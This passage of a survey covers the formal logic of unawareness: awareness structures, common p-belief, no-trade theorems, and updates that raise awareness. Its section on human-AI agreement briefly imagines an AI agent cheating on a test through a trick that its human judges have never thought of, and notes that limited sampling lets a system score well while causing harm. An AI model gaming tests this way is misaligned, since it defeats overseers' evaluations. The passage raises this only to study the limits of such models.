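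Let $a$ stand for "the patient has anaemia", $h$ for "the patient has hairy cell leukaemia" (a rare blood cancer) and $g$ for "the patient has Gaucher disease" (a rare inherited disorder). The doctor has heard only of anaemia.

| State | Vocabulary | Doctor is aware of | Specialist is aware of |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\omega_1$ | $a$ | $a$ | $a$ |
| $\omega_2$ | $a$, $h$ | $a$ | $a$, $h$ |
| $\omega_3$ | $a$, $g$ | $a$ | $a$, $g$ |

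Suppose the doctor cannot rule out any of the three states. Her awareness is the same in all of them, as the restriction requires. But she is aware of everything in $\omega_1$ and not in the other two, so she is unsure whether she is aware of everything. If she then learns that the specialist has had extra training, she rules out $\omega_1$. In both remaining states the specialist is aware of something that she is not, so she knows that there is such a thing, even though no single disease fits that description in both states.

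According to Halpern and Rêgo, the doctor can consider possible a state whose vocabulary includes $h$, even though she has never heard of hairy cell leukaemia, because $h$ and $g$ are to her only labels for things she can't identify, and exchanging them would not change anything she knows. The number of labels does matter. If she thinks that one specialist may be aware of something she is not, and that a second may be aware of something that neither she nor the first is aware of, she has to consider possible a state with at least two labels that mean nothing to her.

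Halpern and Rêgo also suggest that an agent should not use the same empty label in every state it considers possible. The table satisfies this rule, since $\omega_3$ lacks $h$ and $\omega_2$ lacks $g$. Under the rule, we no longer need a separate awareness set, because an agent is aware of a sentence exactly when the sentence can be expressed in every state the agent considers possible. Without quantifiers, the axioms are then the same as those of unawareness structures. So the repaired logic keeps those structures' account of knowledge and adds knowledge of one's own unawareness, which Halpern and Rêgo do not see how to express directly in unawareness structures.

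Walker objects that the repair relies on "impossible" states. Martha knows all the rules of her game, so a state with more rules in its vocabulary has a different standard of completeness from the real one. Economists describe an agent by what it would choose and receive in each state, and Walker doubts that one can say what Martha would receive in such a state. Walker instead keeps one vocabulary and attaches to each state a conjecture, true or false, about whether the agent is aware of everything there. The agent's beliefs depend on the conjectures, but whether the agent is actually aware of everything depends on the awareness set. Martha can then be aware of everything and still consider possible a state where she conjectures that she is not.

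This is simpler, and it covers both Martha and Eunice. But the conjecture is only a yes or no about one agent, so the doctor could not use it to explain why she is referring her patient to this specialist rather than to another family doctor. The objection also seems weaker for diseases than for the rules of a game, because there could easily have been one more disease than there is, and a state that contains it is an ordinary possibility.

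### Comparing what two agents are aware of

Quantifying over sentences makes the logic hard to use in software. Halpern and Rêgo prove that the 2006 version is undecidable, which means that no program can determine for every sentence whether it is valid (true in every state of every model). A program can list the valid sentences one by one, but if a sentence has not yet appeared, we cannot in general tell whether it ever will.

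Ågotnes and Alechina (2014), in *A Logic for Reasoning about Knowledge of Unawareness*, avoid this by noticing how little of the quantifiers' power the doctor needs. They remove the variables and add two kinds of sentence:

- $C_i$, full awareness: agent $i$ is aware of everything in the state's vocabulary.
- $R_{ij}$, relative awareness: agent $j$ is aware of everything that agent $i$ is aware of.

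In the table, $C_d$ and $R_{sd}$ are true in $\omega_1$ and false in the other two states. What the doctor knows after ruling out $\omega_1$ is now:

$$K_d\,\neg R_{sd}$$

The doctor knows that the specialist is aware of something she is unaware of. If she knows only that there is something she is unaware of, written $K_d\neg C_d$, the specialist may not be aware of anything more than she is.

Under the axioms for the new sentences, relative awareness is reflexive and transitive. If $R_{ij}$ holds and $i$ is aware of a sentence, so is $j$. An agent with full awareness is aware of every sentence and of everything that any other agent is aware of, and if $C_i$ and $R_{ij}$ hold, then so does $C_j$. Ågotnes and Alechina prove that these axioms, with the usual ones for knowledge and awareness, are complete, and that the logic is decidable. Deciding whether a sentence could be true takes memory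 that grows only polynomially with the sentence's length, and the problem is PSPACE-complete, as it is for the ordinary logic of knowledge with two or more agents. Automatically checking what several programs know about gaps in each other's awareness therefore takes little extra computation.

An early version of this logic, from 2007, omitted the two usual restrictions. Adding them brought back the problem of the agent who is never unsure, so the 2014 version borrows the idea of giving each state a vocabulary. But it lets a sentence be true in a state whose vocabulary does not contain it. Ågotnes and Alechina say that nobody in the Middle Ages could have been aware that a hydrogen atom consists of one proton and one electron, but that it was arguably still true.

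Yoram Moses pointed out that the logic cannot express "the client knows that there is something that the broker *knows* and the client is unaware of". This limitation matters because that statement is closer to the reason for most referrals. A doctor, for example, would get little help from a specialist who had heard of a disease but knew nothing about it.

### Can one know that one does not know everything?

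So far, whether an agent is sure that something is missing has depended on the states it considers possible. Rathke (2026), in *Knowing that you do not know everything*, argues for a general limit: a rational agent cannot know whether she knows everything. The argument uses events, not sentences, and only two assumptions: truth, and monotonicity, which means that if $E \subseteq F$, then $K(E) \subseteq K(F)$. Rathke does not assume necessitation, so there may be states in which the agent does not know $\Omega$. Rathke takes $\neg K(\Omega)$ to represent the agent's lack of knowledge. The main result is that she never knows this event:

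$$K(\neg K(\Omega)) = \emptyset$$

The set $K(\neg K(\Omega))$ is a subset of $\neg K(\Omega)$ by truth. Since $\neg K(\Omega)$ is a subset of $\Omega$, monotonicity makes $K(\neg K(\Omega))$ a subset of $K(\Omega)$ as well. No state is in both $K(\Omega)$ and its complement, so $K(\neg K(\Omega))$ is empty.

Rathke concludes that the agent cannot tell whether her knowledge is complete, because introspection about $\neg K(\Omega)$ yields nothing whether or not that event is empty. If she discovers something today, she may know that she did not know everything yesterday. But the theorem also applies to what she knows today, so she still cannot tell whether anything is left to discover.

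The theorem is correct, but this interpretation seems too broad. As in the version of Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini's theorem without necessitation, an agent who does not know $\Omega$ knows nothing. Rathke's theorem therefore amounts to the claim that nobody can know that they know nothing. An agent can easily know that she does not know everything, in the usual sense of those words. For example, Ann, who has had no text from San Francisco, knows that she does not know whether it is sunny there. And if $K(\Omega) = \Omega$, as in most models, the agent knows $K(\Omega)$ in every state.

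Rathke also suggests that $K(\Omega)$ could serve as an awareness set. But whether a state is in $K(\Omega)$ doesn't depend on which event we are interested in, so $K(\Omega)$ cannot represent a tenant who is aware of the boiler and unaware of radon in the same state. Representing such a tenant requires more than sets of states.

### Unawareness of objects

Board and Chung supply the missing information by attaching a list of objects to each event. Economists who study contracts had been writing about people who are "unaware, but aware that they are unaware", in Jean Tirole's words. Tirole's buyer and seller know that there may be a better product design than any they have thought of, and may therefore leave room to renegotiate. Most formal models of unawareness could not describe such people, and Board and Chung wrote their papers in response to this gap.

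In Board and Chung's model (Journal of Mechanism and Institution Design, 2022), an event is a pair $(R, S)$, where $R$ is the set of states in which the event holds and $S$ is the set of objects that its description mentions. "The dog barked" and "the dog barked and the cat either did or did not meow" hold in the same states, but only the second mentions the cat. An agent is aware of an event if it is aware of every object in $S$. As usual, explicit knowledge is implicit knowledge plus awareness.

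Suppose an insurer is aware of a house's basement and roof, while the customer has thought only of his own income. The customer cannot know that the insurer is aware of the roof and he is not, because he would have to be aware of the roof himself. But he can know that the insurer is aware of something he is unaware of, since this statement mentions neither the roof nor the basement. He knows it if it is true in every state he considers possible.

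"Something" here means an object that exists in the state in question. Objects can exist in some states and not in others, so the customer can also be unsure whether he has missed anything, for the same reason as the doctor. Board and Chung (2021), in *Object-based unawareness*, give a system of axioms for the model and verify that it satisfies Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini's necessary conditions for a plausible notion of unawareness.

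Board and Chung apply the model to a rule of contract law under which courts interpret an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. For example, an insurance policy might cover a hip replacement only if it is "medically necessary", leaving it unclear whether a patient who can walk, but in great pain, is covered. The traditional argument for the rule, dating back to Francis Bacon, is that it encourages insurers to write clearly. Board and Chung reply that if clearer terms make a policy more valuable, the market already rewards the insurer for writing them. They argue instead that if the insurer is aware of more than the customer, and the customer knows this, the rule minimises the chance that he turns down a worthwhile policy for fear of being exploited. If both are aware of the same things, they find no efficiency reason to prefer this rule to its opposite.

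In this model, an agent can be unaware of objects but not of properties. For example, the customer might not think of the roof, but he understands what it means for something to leak.

### Awareness of other agents

One kind of object that an agent may need to be aware of is another agent. Naumov and Pavlova (2025), in *An Epistemic Perspective on Agent Awareness*, ask what it means for one agent to be aware of another that has a certain property, and find two answers. They illustrate them with rules for a building with security guards and robots:

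- A robot of series i17 must introduce itself if a guard becomes aware of its presence.
- A guard must report any sighting of a series i17 robot.

The rule about introductions applies when the guard knows that this particular machine is there, whether or not the guard knows its series. If the guard had to know the series already, there would be little point in an introduction. Naumov and Pavlova call this awareness *de re*, "of the thing". The rule about reports applies only if the guard knows that there is an i17 robot. This is awareness *de dicto*, "of what is said". With $g$ for the guard, we can write the two as follows:

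$$\text{de re:}\quad \exists x\,\big(\mathit{i17}(x) \land K_g\,\mathit{Present}(x)\big)$$
$$\text{de dicto:}\quad K_g\,\exists x\,\big(\mathit{i17}(x) \land \mathit{Present}(x)\big)$$

The doctor is aware of the specialist's extra concepts only de dicto, meaning that the doctor knows there are such concepts but isn't aware of any particular one. In a formula for this kind of knowledge, the quantifier comes after the knowledge operator. It would come before the operator if the doctor knew of a particular concept.

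An agent can have either kind of awareness without the other. In another of their examples, a woman leaving a museum sees an unmarked police car parked outside. A message tells her that the self-driving taxi she ordered has arrived, but it is around the corner, out of sight. As far as she knows, the car in front of her could be the taxi. She is aware of the police car de re, because that car is there in every state she considers possible, and it is in fact a police car. She is aware of the taxi only de dicto, because every state she considers possible contains a taxi, but not always the same vehicle.

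Naumov and Pavlova build a logic with an operator for each kind of awareness and one for what an agent knows about itself, and prove that its axioms are complete. One axiom is that an agent that is aware of something de dicto knows that it is. The corresponding principle for de re awareness fails, since the woman does not know that she is aware of a police car. A robot given a rule for what to do when it is aware of a police car de re therefore could not always tell whether the rule applied.

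Naumov and Pavlova deliberately treat awareness as a form of knowledge, so their logic has a different subject from the others in this section. The woman at the museum has the concept of a police car and could wonder whether she is looking at one, so in the terms used here she is uncertain rather than unaware.

### Partial awareness of a concept

There are intermediate cases between having a concept and lacking it. In *Partial Awareness*, Halpern and Piermont (2018) consider someone who wants a new computer and has read about quantum computers in a magazine. She knows that they can factor large numbers faster than ordinary computers, but she has never heard of qubit states, on which quantum computing is based.

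To model her, Halpern and Piermont distinguish properties from concepts, which are combinations of properties. Suppose a quantum computer is by definition a computer that also has a certain quantum property. The buyer is aware of the concept of a quantum computer, and of the property of being a computer, but not of the quantum property. She can nevertheless know that there is some property $Y$ that makes the difference:

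$$K_b\,\exists Y\,\forall x\,\big(\mathit{Quantum}(x) \leftrightarrow \mathit{Computer}(x) \land Y(x)\big)$$

She can even reason about the missing property, though she cannot name it. For example, she might know that whatever distinguishes quantum computers must also make them expensive.

This helps with contracts, because a contract can refer only to what the parties can put into words. A slightly simplified version of an example from Halpern and Piermont has a buyer, a seller and one machine. Both parties are aware of a property $F$, but neither is aware of a property $H$, and the machine is worth its price to the buyer only if it has $H$. The buyer cannot rule out any of three states, which also differ in what "quantum computer" means.

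| State | A quantum computer has | This machine has | Is it a quantum computer? | Is it worth the price? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $F$ and $H$ | $F$ and $H$ | yes | yes |
| 2 | $F$ and $H$ | only $F$ | no | no |
| 3 | neither $F$ nor $H$ | neither | yes | no |

Because the buyer is unaware of $H$, she cannot write a contract to pay only if the machine has it. But she can agree to pay only if the machine is a quantum computer *and* has $F$. Both conditions hold only in state 1, so this contract gives the same result as one that mentions $H$. Asking only for a quantum computer would not be enough, because in state 3 she would get one that she does not want.

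The example assumes that the buyer cares about a difference she cannot describe. Halpern and Piermont also consider a buyer who values only the properties she is aware of. She would pay no more for a quantum computer than for an ordinary one with the same familiar properties, so naming the concept in a contract would gain her nothing. But they find it fairly common for people to care about properties they are unaware of. For example, people buy a stock because others are buying it, and assume that it must have some good property they have not thought of. They suspect that such reasoning contributes to the high prices of some cryptocurrencies.

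## Beliefs, agreement and trade under unawareness

Someone who buys a stock because others are buying it has drawn a conclusion from their behaviour. How much the buyer should pay depends on how likely that conclusion is to be true. In the models so far, an agent either knows an event or does not, so we cannot express this likelihood. We therefore replace each agent's possibility set with a probability distribution.

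### Type spaces and common p-belief

In the standard model, which John Harsanyi introduced in 1967, each agent $i$ has a type $t_i(\omega)$ at each state $\omega$. A type is a probability distribution over states, and the model is called a type space. Each state fixes every agent's type, so a distribution over states is also a distribution over what the other agents believe, what they believe about each other, and so on without end.

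To turn the weather story into a type space, suppose it rains in San Francisco on half of all days, and the friend texts Ann on nine sunny days out of ten. The probabilities are 0.5 for rain ($t$), 0.05 for sun without a text ($s$) and 0.45 for sun with a text ($u$). If no text comes, only $s$ and $t$ remain possible for Ann, and she assigns sunshine a probability of $0.05/0.55$, or one in eleven. When Bob sees the sun, he assigns a probability of 0.9 to Ann having received a text.

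An agent $p$-believes an event if it gives the event a probability of at least $p$:

$$B_i^p(E) = \{\omega : t_i(\omega)(E) \ge p\}$$

We define mutual $p$-belief, $B^p(E)$, and common $p$-belief, $C^p(E)$, like mutual and common knowledge, with $B_i^p$ in place of $K_i$:

$$C^p(E) = B^p(E) \cap B^p(B^p(E)) \cap B^p(B^p(B^p(E))) \cap \dots$$

With $p = 1$ this is common certainty. It differs from common knowledge in that people can be certain of something false.

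The sunshine is never common knowledge between Ann and Bob, but it is common 0.9-belief once the text has come. At $u$ both are certain that it is sunny, and $u$ is the only state where both give sunshine a probability of at least 0.9. At $u$, Ann is certain of $u$ and Bob gives it probability 0.9, so $B^{0.9}(\{u\}) = \{u\}$, and every further step gives the same result.

### Beliefs in one vocabulary

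*Unawareness, beliefs, and speculative trade* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2013) combines type spaces with the several state spaces of an unawareness structure. In an unawareness type space, agent $i$'s type at state $\omega$, written $t_i(\omega)$, is a distribution over the states of a single space, which is no richer than the one containing $\omega$. At $\ell n$, for example, the owner's type is a distribution over $\ell$ and $\bar{\ell}$.

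As with possibility sets, erasing part of a state's description must not make the agent aware of anything new. It also must not change the agent's probabilities for anything it was already aware of, as long as the remaining vocabulary can express it. Agents are also certain of their own types. An agent may give the real state zero probability, even when we describe that state in the agent's own vocabulary, so these agents can be wrong as well as unaware.

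An agent is aware of an event if its type lies in a space that can express the event. Otherwise, the agent's probability for the event is undefined, not zero. As Schipper notes, $B_i^0(E) = A_i(E)$, meaning that an agent assigns an event a probability of at least zero exactly when it is aware of the event. Someone who gives a lawsuit zero probability is certain it won't happen, and would sell insurance against it for almost nothing. The buyer of the firm has no probability for either a lawsuit or its absence, and would not think of selling the insurance.

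The main properties of unawareness still hold. For instance, nobody assigns positive probability to being unaware of a particular event, and an event can be common certainty only if everyone is aware of it.

### Agreeing to disagree

Ann and Bob start from a common prior, with probabilities 0.5, 0.05 and 0.45. Each updates it on different information to get a posterior probability. On a sunny day without a text, Ann's posterior for sunshine is 1/11 and Bob's is 1. Ann knows that they disagree, because Bob can see the weather and so is certain whether it is sunny, but she does not know whether his posterior is 1 or 0.

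Aumann proved in 1976 that if two agents have a common prior $P$, and it is common knowledge that the first assigns an event $E$ posterior probability $q_1$ and the second assigns it $q_2$, then $q_1 = q_2$. Agents with a common prior can therefore disagree about the probability of $E$ only if their posteriors are not common knowledge.

To see why, let $R$ be the set of states reachable from the real one. Since the posteriors are common knowledge, the first agent's posterior is $q_1$ in every state in $R$. The set $R$ consists of whole cells of the first agent's partition, and in each such cell $C$ we have $P(E \cap C) = q_1 P(C)$. Summing over the cells gives $P(E \cap R) = q_1 P(R)$. But $R$ also consists of whole cells of the second agent's partition, so the same argument gives $P(E \cap R) = q_2 P(R)$. As long as $P(R)$ is not zero, both posteriors equal $P(E \mid R)$, though the agents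 may have quite different information.

Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey applied similar reasoning to trade in 1982. Suppose two traders with a common prior have no reason to trade except their private information. If it is common knowledge that both are willing to trade, then both are indifferent. Whatever the buyer gains, the seller loses. The buyer is willing in every reachable state, so the buyer's average gain is at least zero in each of the buyer's cells, and therefore over $R$. The seller is also willing in every reachable state, so the buyer's average gain over $R$ is at most zero. That average must therefore be exactly zero, so neither trader expects to gain in any cell.

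This is why a careful seller considers what an eager buyer knows. Once both are willing to trade and each knows that the other is willing, neither has an informational advantage left to exploit.

### A common prior without common concepts

Schipper calls it misleading, under unawareness, to interpret a common prior in the usual way, as what everyone believed at an earlier stage before receiving private information. At that stage, the owner and the buyer would both have been aware of the lawsuit and the innovation. Receiving information would then have made the owner unaware of one and the buyer unaware of the other, which makes little sense.

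The alternative is to start from the agents' present beliefs and ask whether a single set of probabilities fits them all. Meier and Schipper (2014), in *Speculative Trade under Unawareness*, define a prior as a family of distributions $P^S$, one for each space $S$. The distributions must agree with each other, so that the probability of $\ell$ in $S_\ell$ is the sum of the probabilities of $\ell n$ and $\ell\bar{n}$ in $S_{\ell n}$. They must also match the agent's beliefs. For finite spaces and any event $E$ that $S$ can express, the condition is:

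$$P^S(E \cap A_i(E) \cap S) = \sum_{\omega \in A_i(E) \cap S} t_i(\omega)(E)\,P^S(\omega)$$

The condition requires the prior probability of $E$ to be a weighted average of the probabilities that the agent assigns to $E$ where the agent is aware of $E$. It imposes no constraint where the agent is unaware of $E$. A common prior is a family that satisfies the condition for every agent.

Suppose the owner gives the lawsuit a probability of 1/2, and the buyer gives the innovation a probability of 1/2. One common prior gives each of the four states in $S_{\ell n}$ a probability of 1/4. Another gives 1/2 to $\ell n$ and 1/2 to $\bar{\ell}\bar{n}$, so the lawsuit and the innovation always happen together or not at all. Both priors fit the parties' beliefs because neither party has a view about how the two events are related. A common prior would still exist if the owner's probability were 0.9 and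 the buyer's were 0.1. The common prior assumption is very weak in this example because the owner and the buyer share no uncertain event about which their probabilities could conflict.

### The owner sells

At the real state, the owner thinks a share is equally likely to be worth $80 or $100, and so values it at $90. The buyer thinks it is equally likely to be worth $100 or $120, and values it at $110. We also need their valuations in the poorer spaces to find out what each believes about the other.

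| Space of the state | Owner values a share at | Buyer values a share at |
|---|---|---|
| $S_{\ell n}$ | $90 | $110 |
| $S_\ell$ | $90 | $100 |
| $S_n$ | $100 | $110 |
| $S_\emptyset$ | $100 | $100 |

The real state lies in $S_{\ell n}$, where both strictly prefer to trade at $100. The owner reasons in $S_\ell$, where the buyer values a share at $100 and is indifferent, so the owner sees nothing suspicious in the offer. The buyer reasons in $S_n$ and thinks the owner is indifferent. In every row, the owner's valuation is at most $100 and the buyer's is at least $100, so both are willing to trade in every state of every space. Their willingness is therefore common certainty.

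The owner therefore sells. There is a common prior and common certainty that both are willing to trade, yet both strictly expect to gain. Milgrom and Stokey's theorem rules out this combination when everyone is aware of everything. The owner would sell at $100 at any probability of a lawsuit above zero, not just 1/2. The original 2003 version by Heifetz and colleagues uses no probabilities.

The trade is possible because the value of a share depends on the vocabulary used to describe the state. At $\ell\bar{n}$ a share is worth $80, but at $\bar{n}$, which describes the same situation without the lawsuit, it is worth $100. As a result, some statements about valuations are not events in the model's sense. For example, "the buyer values a share at no more than $100" holds at $*$ but not at the fuller descriptions in $S_{\ell n}$. Meier and Schipper therefore define belief and common certainty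 for sets of states that are not events.

### A tax of one dollar

Now suppose the buyer has to pay the government a tax of $1 a share. A buyer who offers $100 then spends $101. The owner thinks that, as far as the buyer is aware, a share is worth $100, and such a buyer would never make this offer. The owner can infer that the buyer strictly prefers to buy, but nothing the owner is aware of explains why.

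If the price drops to $99, the buyer spends $100 in total, which makes sense to the owner. But the buyer thinks the owner considers the firm worth only $100 a share, and so cannot explain why the owner would accept $99 or any other price below $100. At any price above $99, the owner cannot explain the buyer's offer. Every possible price therefore leaves at least one of them unable to explain the other's willingness to trade.

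Heifetz and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for finite models. Suppose the agents have a non-degenerate common prior, roughly one that gives every type positive probability. Then there is no state where it is common certainty that one agent values something at $x_1$ or less and the other values it at $x_2$ or more, with $x_1 < x_2$. The agents can therefore have common certainty that both are willing to trade, but not that both strictly gain.

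The proof reduces the problem to the standard case, where both agents have the same vocabulary. Suppose such a state existed. Among all the states with this common certainty, we choose one in the space with the poorest vocabulary. The agents there are certain that the common certainty holds, so they give positive probability to other states where it holds. Those states cannot lie in a poorer space, because we chose the poorest. Both agents therefore reason in the same space, and the standard averaging argument rules out the disagreement. For the owner and the buyer, the poorest space is $S_\emptyset$, where both value a share at $100.

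Meier and Schipper extended the theorem to infinite models. They assume that any collection of vocabularies in the model includes one that is no richer than any other in it. Without this assumption, one agent might think a second is less aware, that the second thinks the first is less aware still, and so on forever. The proof would then have no poorest vocabulary to start from. Heifetz and colleagues also generalised Aumann's agreement theorem to unawareness.

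Schipper concludes that an arbitrarily small cost, such as a tax on financial transactions, rules out speculation under unawareness if we also assume that nobody will trade with a person whose behaviour they cannot explain. But the owner still expects to make $10 a share by selling at $100, and might decide not to worry about the buyer's reasons. Still, the theorem counters the suspicion that a model with unawareness can accommodate any behaviour. It also weakens one motivation for the original example, which Heifetz and colleagues compared with the huge volume of speculative currency trading, because currency traders usually pay some cost on each trade.

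According to Meier and Schipper, Board and Chung proved a no-trade theorem for unawareness of objects that holds whether every agent is certain that it is aware of everything or every agent is certain that it is unaware of something. Simon Grant and John Quiggin argued in 2013 that people who have become aware of new things before, and who see that others differ from them in awareness, should infer that they may be unaware of something now. If the owner and the buyer reason this way and are also cautious about unpleasant surprises, they may refuse the trade at $100 even without a tax.

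### No bets, but no common prior

In the standard model, the converse of the no-trade theorem also holds. If there is no bet from which it is common certainty that both sides strictly gain, then the agents have a common prior. The common prior assumption can therefore be interpreted without referring to an earlier stage, because agents have a common prior exactly when no such bet exists. An interpretation like this would be especially useful under unawareness, where the idea of an earlier stage makes no sense, but Heifetz and colleagues found a counterexample to the converse in that setting.

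Two shareholders, Alice and Bob, are both aware of a possible lawsuit. Alice gives it a probability of 30% and Bob gives it 70%. Alice is not sure whether Bob has thought of the lawsuit, and she believes that his awareness of it is independent of whether it will happen. No common prior fits these beliefs, because the probability of the lawsuit given that Bob is aware of it would have to be both 30% and 70%.

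Alice and Bob would both like to bet on the lawsuit, but they can never have common certainty that both strictly gain. Alice cannot rule out that Bob has never thought of the lawsuit. If he hasn't, he would picture an Alice who has never thought of it either, and he would consider only one state, in which whatever he wins she loses. Adding a small payment to make the bet attractive to both possible Bobs would work in the standard model but not here, because the unaware Bob would see that Alice was simply giving him money.

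So if agents have no such bet available, we cannot conclude that they have a common prior, because they may just be unsure of each other's awareness.

### Speculation without common knowledge

Galanis (2018), in *Speculation Under Unawareness*, concludes that unawareness cannot generate speculation if common knowledge is part of the setting, as it is for Aumann and for Milgrom and Stokey. This seems to contradict the sale at $100. The two can probably be reconciled by defining speculation as a trade in which it is common knowledge that both sides strictly gain. The owner and the buyer have common certainty only that both are willing to trade, so their sale would not count as speculation.

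Galanis finds, however, that without common knowledge, unawareness can lead investors with a common prior to speculate. This speculation includes bets made in equilibrium, where each investor responds optimally to the others' strategies, and bets that are always beneficial. Ruling out these bets requires stronger conditions on the investors' awareness.

Galanis's earlier model, in which an agent may be unaware of a theorem that links two facts, allows a different kind of disagreement. Suppose the three states in the story of the stolen horse are equally likely, so the prior probability of a break-in is one in three. Holmes gives a break-in a probability of zero because the dog did not bark. Watson, who has not thought of the dog, gives a break-in a probability of one in three. In Watson's vocabulary, the only one they share, Holmes's posterior is also one in three. Galanis shows that the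 posteriors in the shared vocabulary can be common knowledge and equal, as Aumann's theorem requires, while one agent's actual posterior is different and the other agent cannot reason about it.

Holmes could sell Watson a $1 ticket that pays $3 if a thief broke in. Watson would consider this fair to both of them, and Holmes would be certain to keep the dollar. A one-cent fee would stop Watson from buying, since he is only indifferent about buying the ticket.

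### Agreement between people and AI agents

Aumann's theorem shows that agents cannot agree to disagree, but it does not establish how long they must talk to reach agreement. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) analyzes this question for groups of humans and AI agents to study how hard it is to make AI systems act on human preferences. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) is the published version of the analysis.

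There are $N$ agents and $M$ tasks. Each task has up to $D$ states and an objective that gives every state a score between 0 and 1. For example, a task might be to judge whether an AI system's output is harmless, with each state describing a prompt, the system's response and the tools it used. The agents take turns announcing the score they expect, and use each other's announcements to rule out states. They agree on a task when any two agents' expected scores differ by at most $\varepsilon$ with probability greater than $1 - \delta$.

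Nayebi allows the agents' priors to differ by a distance $\nu$, which affects one of the bounds below. If each agent has a single prior, the distance between two agents is the sum, over all states, of the absolute differences between the probabilities they assign. For Alice and Bob, considering only whether the lawsuit happens, the distance is $|0.3 - 0.7| + |0.7 - 0.3| = 0.8$. It is zero exactly when there is a common prior. Nayebi suggests that AI systems and humans may start with fairly close priors because the systems learn from data that humans produced.

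The procedure has two stages for each task. The agents first exchange messages until their remaining beliefs are compatible with some common prior. This always happens eventually, since in the extreme case everyone has identified the real state and the old priors no longer matter. Each agent can narrow down its information fewer than $D$ times, and as long as the agents disagree, at least one of them does so every $N$ messages or so. The first stage therefore takes on the order of $N^2 D$ messages. In the second stage, the agents adopt the common prior and continue with a method that Scott Aaronson published in 2005. Over all tasks, the number of messages $T$ satisfies:

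$$T = O\!\left(M N^2 D + \frac{M^3 N^7}{\varepsilon^2 \delta^2}\right)$$

The same bound holds if the agents announce only "high", "medium" or "low" instead of exact numbers.

Nayebi also proves that every procedure needs at least about $M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits in the worst case. For a narrower class of procedures, in which the agents first construct a common prior and no single message can shift their beliefs too far, the minimum rises to about $M N^2 (D\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon))$. In this class, differences between priors require more communication as the number of states grows.

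Nayebi concludes that giving AI systems all human values is intractable, and that we should agree on a short list instead. The lower bound supports this only if the full list is enormous. Ignoring constant factors, the lower bound for ten agents with five tasks and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is about 1,700 bits, or roughly 200 characters of text. With $\delta = 0.1$ as well, the second term of the upper bound is about 12.5 trillion messages, so the amount of communication needed could lie almost anywhere in between. Nayebi presents the procedures as proof that agreement is possible, and does not recommend using them.

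Another result is that when there are very many states and agents can check only a limited sample, the sample will miss some rare and harmful ones, so a system can score well and still do damage. Nayebi recommends concentrating human oversight on the states that matter most for safety. This assumes that somebody can describe them.

The framework cannot represent an agent who lacks a concept. Each task has one fixed set of states, every agent's information is a partition of that set, and all the partitions are common knowledge. If an AI agent has found a way to cheat on a test that the human judges have never thought of, the model has to treat the judges as having considered the trick but being unable to tell whether the agent is using it. They could then learn whether it is from the agent's announcements. The owner and the buyer could not learn about the innovation or the lawsuit in this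 way. If the buyer announced a valuation of $110, the owner would find no state in which the buyer would say so.

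## How agents become aware and revise their beliefs

A valuation of $110 would make sense to the owner if someone mentioned the innovation. Hearing about the innovation would change the owner's model differently than learning a fact would.

### Adding and splitting states

An agent that learns a fact rules out the states where the fact is false, as the muddy children did when their father spoke. When an owner first hears of the innovation, each state splits in two and none is ruled out. The state $\ell$, in which the lawsuit happens, becomes $\ell n$ (with the innovation) and $\ell\bar{n}$ (without it), and $\bar{\ell}$ splits in the same way.

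Awareness can also grow when an agent adds states. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson imagine someone deciding whether to see a foreign film. She thinks it will be in French or German, and a thriller or a comedy, which makes four possibilities. If it occurs to her that the language may be easy or difficult to follow, each possibility splits in two. Philosophers call this refinement. If it occurs to her that the film may be a drama, she adds a French drama and a German one to a list she had thought complete, which is called expansion.

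The usual rule for learning is conditioning. After learning $A$, an agent's new probability for $B$ is its old probability for $B$ given $A$:

$$P_A(B) = \frac{P(A \cap B)}{P(A)}$$

Everything on the right comes from the old distribution, so the agent must already have had probabilities for $A$ and for $A \cap B$. The film-goer had none for a French drama. Treating her as having given dramas a probability of zero would not help, because conditioning never raises a probability from zero, so she would have to remain certain that the film was a thriller or a comedy.

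### Messages that raise awareness

Suppose a neighbour asks the tenant, "Is there radon in your basement?" The tenant now has the concept of radon and can wonder about the answer, but the neighbour hasn't said whether there is any. In practice, she may also learn something from his asking, since he may have found radon in his own basement. A good model should let us separate her new awareness of radon from what she learns from his asking.

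One such model comes from van Ditmarsch, French and Velázquez-Quesada (2012), in *Action models for knowledge and awareness*. They start from awareness sets that amount to vocabularies, and represent a message by one or more actions that may be taking place. For each action $a$, the modeller specifies four things:

- a precondition, which must be true for the action to take place;
- the basic propositions that each agent $i$ becomes aware of, $A_i^+(a)$, or unaware of, $A_i^-(a)$;
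- any basic propositions whose truth value changes;
- the other actions that each agent cannot tell apart from it.

After the message, each state is a pair $(\omega, a)$ of an old state and an action whose precondition holds there. An agent considers $(\omega', a')$ possible at $(\omega, a)$ if it considered $\omega'$ possible at $\omega$ and considers $a'$ possible when $a$ takes place. Its new vocabulary is:

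$$\mathcal{A}_i(\omega, a) = \big(\mathcal{A}_i(\omega) \cup A_i^+(a)\big) \setminus A_i^-(a)$$

A public message needs only one action, because nobody can mistake it for anything else. For a private message we need at least two, one for the message and one for silence. Applied to the owner and the buyer, the definitions give these results:

| Message | Effect on knowledge | Effect on awareness |
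|---|---|---|
| Both hear "The lawsuit will happen" | Both rule out the states without a lawsuit | The buyer becomes aware of the lawsuit |
| Both hear "Will there be a lawsuit?" | Neither learns whether it will happen | The buyer becomes aware of the lawsuit |
| Only the buyer hears the question, and the owner knows that someone may have asked it | The owner no longer knows whether the buyer is aware of the lawsuit | The buyer becomes aware of the lawsuit |
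| Only the buyer hears the question, and the owner suspects nothing | The owner wrongly believes that the buyer is still unaware | The buyer becomes aware of the lawsuit |

Just asking the question could stop the sale. If the buyer gives the lawsuit a probability of 1/2, as the owner does, the buyer's valuation falls from $110 to $100 a share, and the buyer no longer expects to gain from buying at $100. Predicting whether the owner or anyone else would choose to ask it requires game theory.

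Some announcements about a new subject become false when people hear them. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give the example "You are not aware of the fact that Valencia oranges mature in November!" They define implicit knowledge as what an agent would explicitly know after becoming aware of the basic propositions involved. This definition works for plain facts, provided that becoming aware does not change them, but Schipper's objection to it applies to sentences like the one about the oranges.

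### Alfred reads a headline

In their worked example, Alfred knows that England played a football match yesterday and wants to find out who won. He has no idea that England also played rugby. The model has two states, one where England won the football and one where it lost. The modeller records the rugby match as a win in both, which makes no difference to Alfred because he has never thought of it. While looking for the football score, he sees a headline that mentions England's complicated rugby match but does not give the result.

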